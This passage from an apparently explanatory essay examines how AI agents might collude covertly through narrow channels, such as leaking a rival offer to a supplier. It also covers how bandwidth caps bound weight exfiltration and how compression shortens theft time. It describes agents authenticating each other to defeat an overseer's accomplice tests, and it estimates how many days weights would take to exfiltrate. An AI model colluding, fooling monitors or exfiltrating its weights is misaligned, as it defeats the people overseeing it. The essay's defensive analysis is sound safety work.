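Shared expectations are harder to establish. During the week of a negotiation, both agents could easily think of the rival offer, but the supplier's agent must also know whether 41 means "yes" or "no". If it picks a meaning at random, it will be wrong half the time and learn nothing. Repeated dealings could solve this, because the supplier's agent can compare past orders with how past negotiations turned out.

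Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which language models reliably settled on the same obvious choices in coordination games. He also cites preliminary work suggesting that independent agents coordinate better when they have shared materials, repeated interaction and common knowledge. These findings make the second step plausible, but he cites no experiment that tests the whole argument, from choosing the most damaging fact to causing the damage through a narrow channel.

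He also expects more capable agents to gain more from this than more capable monitors do. For example, an overseer can test an agent by posing as its accomplice, but the test fails if the agents can authenticate each other's messages. Narrowing the channel makes authentication harder. If an agent used all 4 bits of a report as proof of identity, an impostor would still have a one in 16 chance of guessing them, and no bits would be left for the message. A 256-bit public key for hidden messages of the kind that Hopper and von Ahn studied would take 64 weeks to send. Narrow channels therefore make it hard to set up elaborate secret codes, but they may be adequate for an obvious one.

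### Why a limit on leakage still bounds something

*Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) discusses a theorem that at first seems to contradict Schroeder de Witt. If an attacker sees one of n possible outputs, the attacker's expected gain can rise by a factor of at most n. For example, seeing one of 16 possible reports can multiply the expected gain by at most 16. This holds whatever the attacker already knows and wants, and whatever code the sender uses, provided that gains are never negative.

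But the same factor can be harmless or disastrous. In an example from Alvim and colleagues, 1,000 users each have a random 10-bit password, and a program reveals one user's password. This multiplies an attacker's chance of success by 1,024. If the attacker needs all 1,000 passwords, the chance of guessing them rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still practically zero. If any one account is enough, the chance rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty.

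The theorem also doesn't apply if a wrong guess causes a loss. Suppose the supplier would earn an extra €50,000 by raising its price if the laboratory has no rival offer, but would lose €50,000 of business if it has one. If both cases are equally likely, raising the price gains nothing on average, so the supplier has no reason to do it. If the agent's one bit tells the supplier whether there is a rival offer, the supplier can raise the price only when there is none and gain €25,000 on average, which is not a multiple of the zero it would gain without the bit. Schroeder de Witt's argument is therefore strongest when the receiver would otherwise be too unsure to act.

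### Protecting a model's weights

Narrowing a channel works much better against someone who wants to copy an AI model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The thief needs nearly all of them, and they take up a lot of space. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* therefore proposes capping how much data can leave the servers running the model. As Rinberg explains in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, if the only wire out carries 100 gigabytes a day, even a thief who controls the whole server can't take more than that. According to Rinberg, Anthropic has adopted such limits.

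The cap can't be lower than the amount of text customers need. Rinberg estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model takes up about a terabyte. A commenter on the post puts both figures at 1–10 terabytes, counting the text from one data centre. A thief who took over all the outgoing traffic could therefore copy the model in about a day. If the thief could use only 1% of the traffic without being noticed, copying would take about 100 days.

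Compression can shorten or lengthen this time. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines how a thief could shrink the weights before sending them. An earlier version, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* (Brown and Mazeika), reported reductions of up to 16 times with little loss of quality, which would cut the 100 days to about six. Rinberg proposes compressing the customers' text so that the company can lower the cap. If the text and the cap both shrank tenfold, the six days would become about 60, giving staff more time to notice the theft.

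The cap offers no such protection for a valuable idea about how to train the model, which might fit in a few kilobytes.

### Limiting what the receiver can do

Schroeder de Witt concludes that designers may have to limit the harm directly, by asking which actions the agents can still take after they have communicated. Suppose the agent that reads the laboratory's archive can spend up to €200 a week, and anything more needs approval from someone who checks independent records. If the agent has no other way to spend money, it can misspend at most €10,400 a year, whatever signals it receives. The laboratory can calculate this limit without finding any covert channels.

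Such limits also restrict legitimate work, and the laboratory has to know which outcomes to limit. If it limits only financial outcomes, the archive agent could still use a signal to delete records. The laboratory also has little control over receivers outside the organisation. For example, it can't limit what a supplier does with information about a rival offer, except by fixing the price in a contract before the agent learns of the offer.

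Keeping the fact from the sender is usually simpler when the receiver is outside. A purchasing agent can reorder gloves without knowing about rival offers, although it might guess that one exists if someone asks it to compare prices. Some facts are harder to withhold. The agent has to know when the operator is on holiday so that it can send requests to someone else, and an accomplice might be waiting for that week. The laboratory can make this signal much less useful by appointing a deputy who reviews requests just as carefully and can also shut the agent down.
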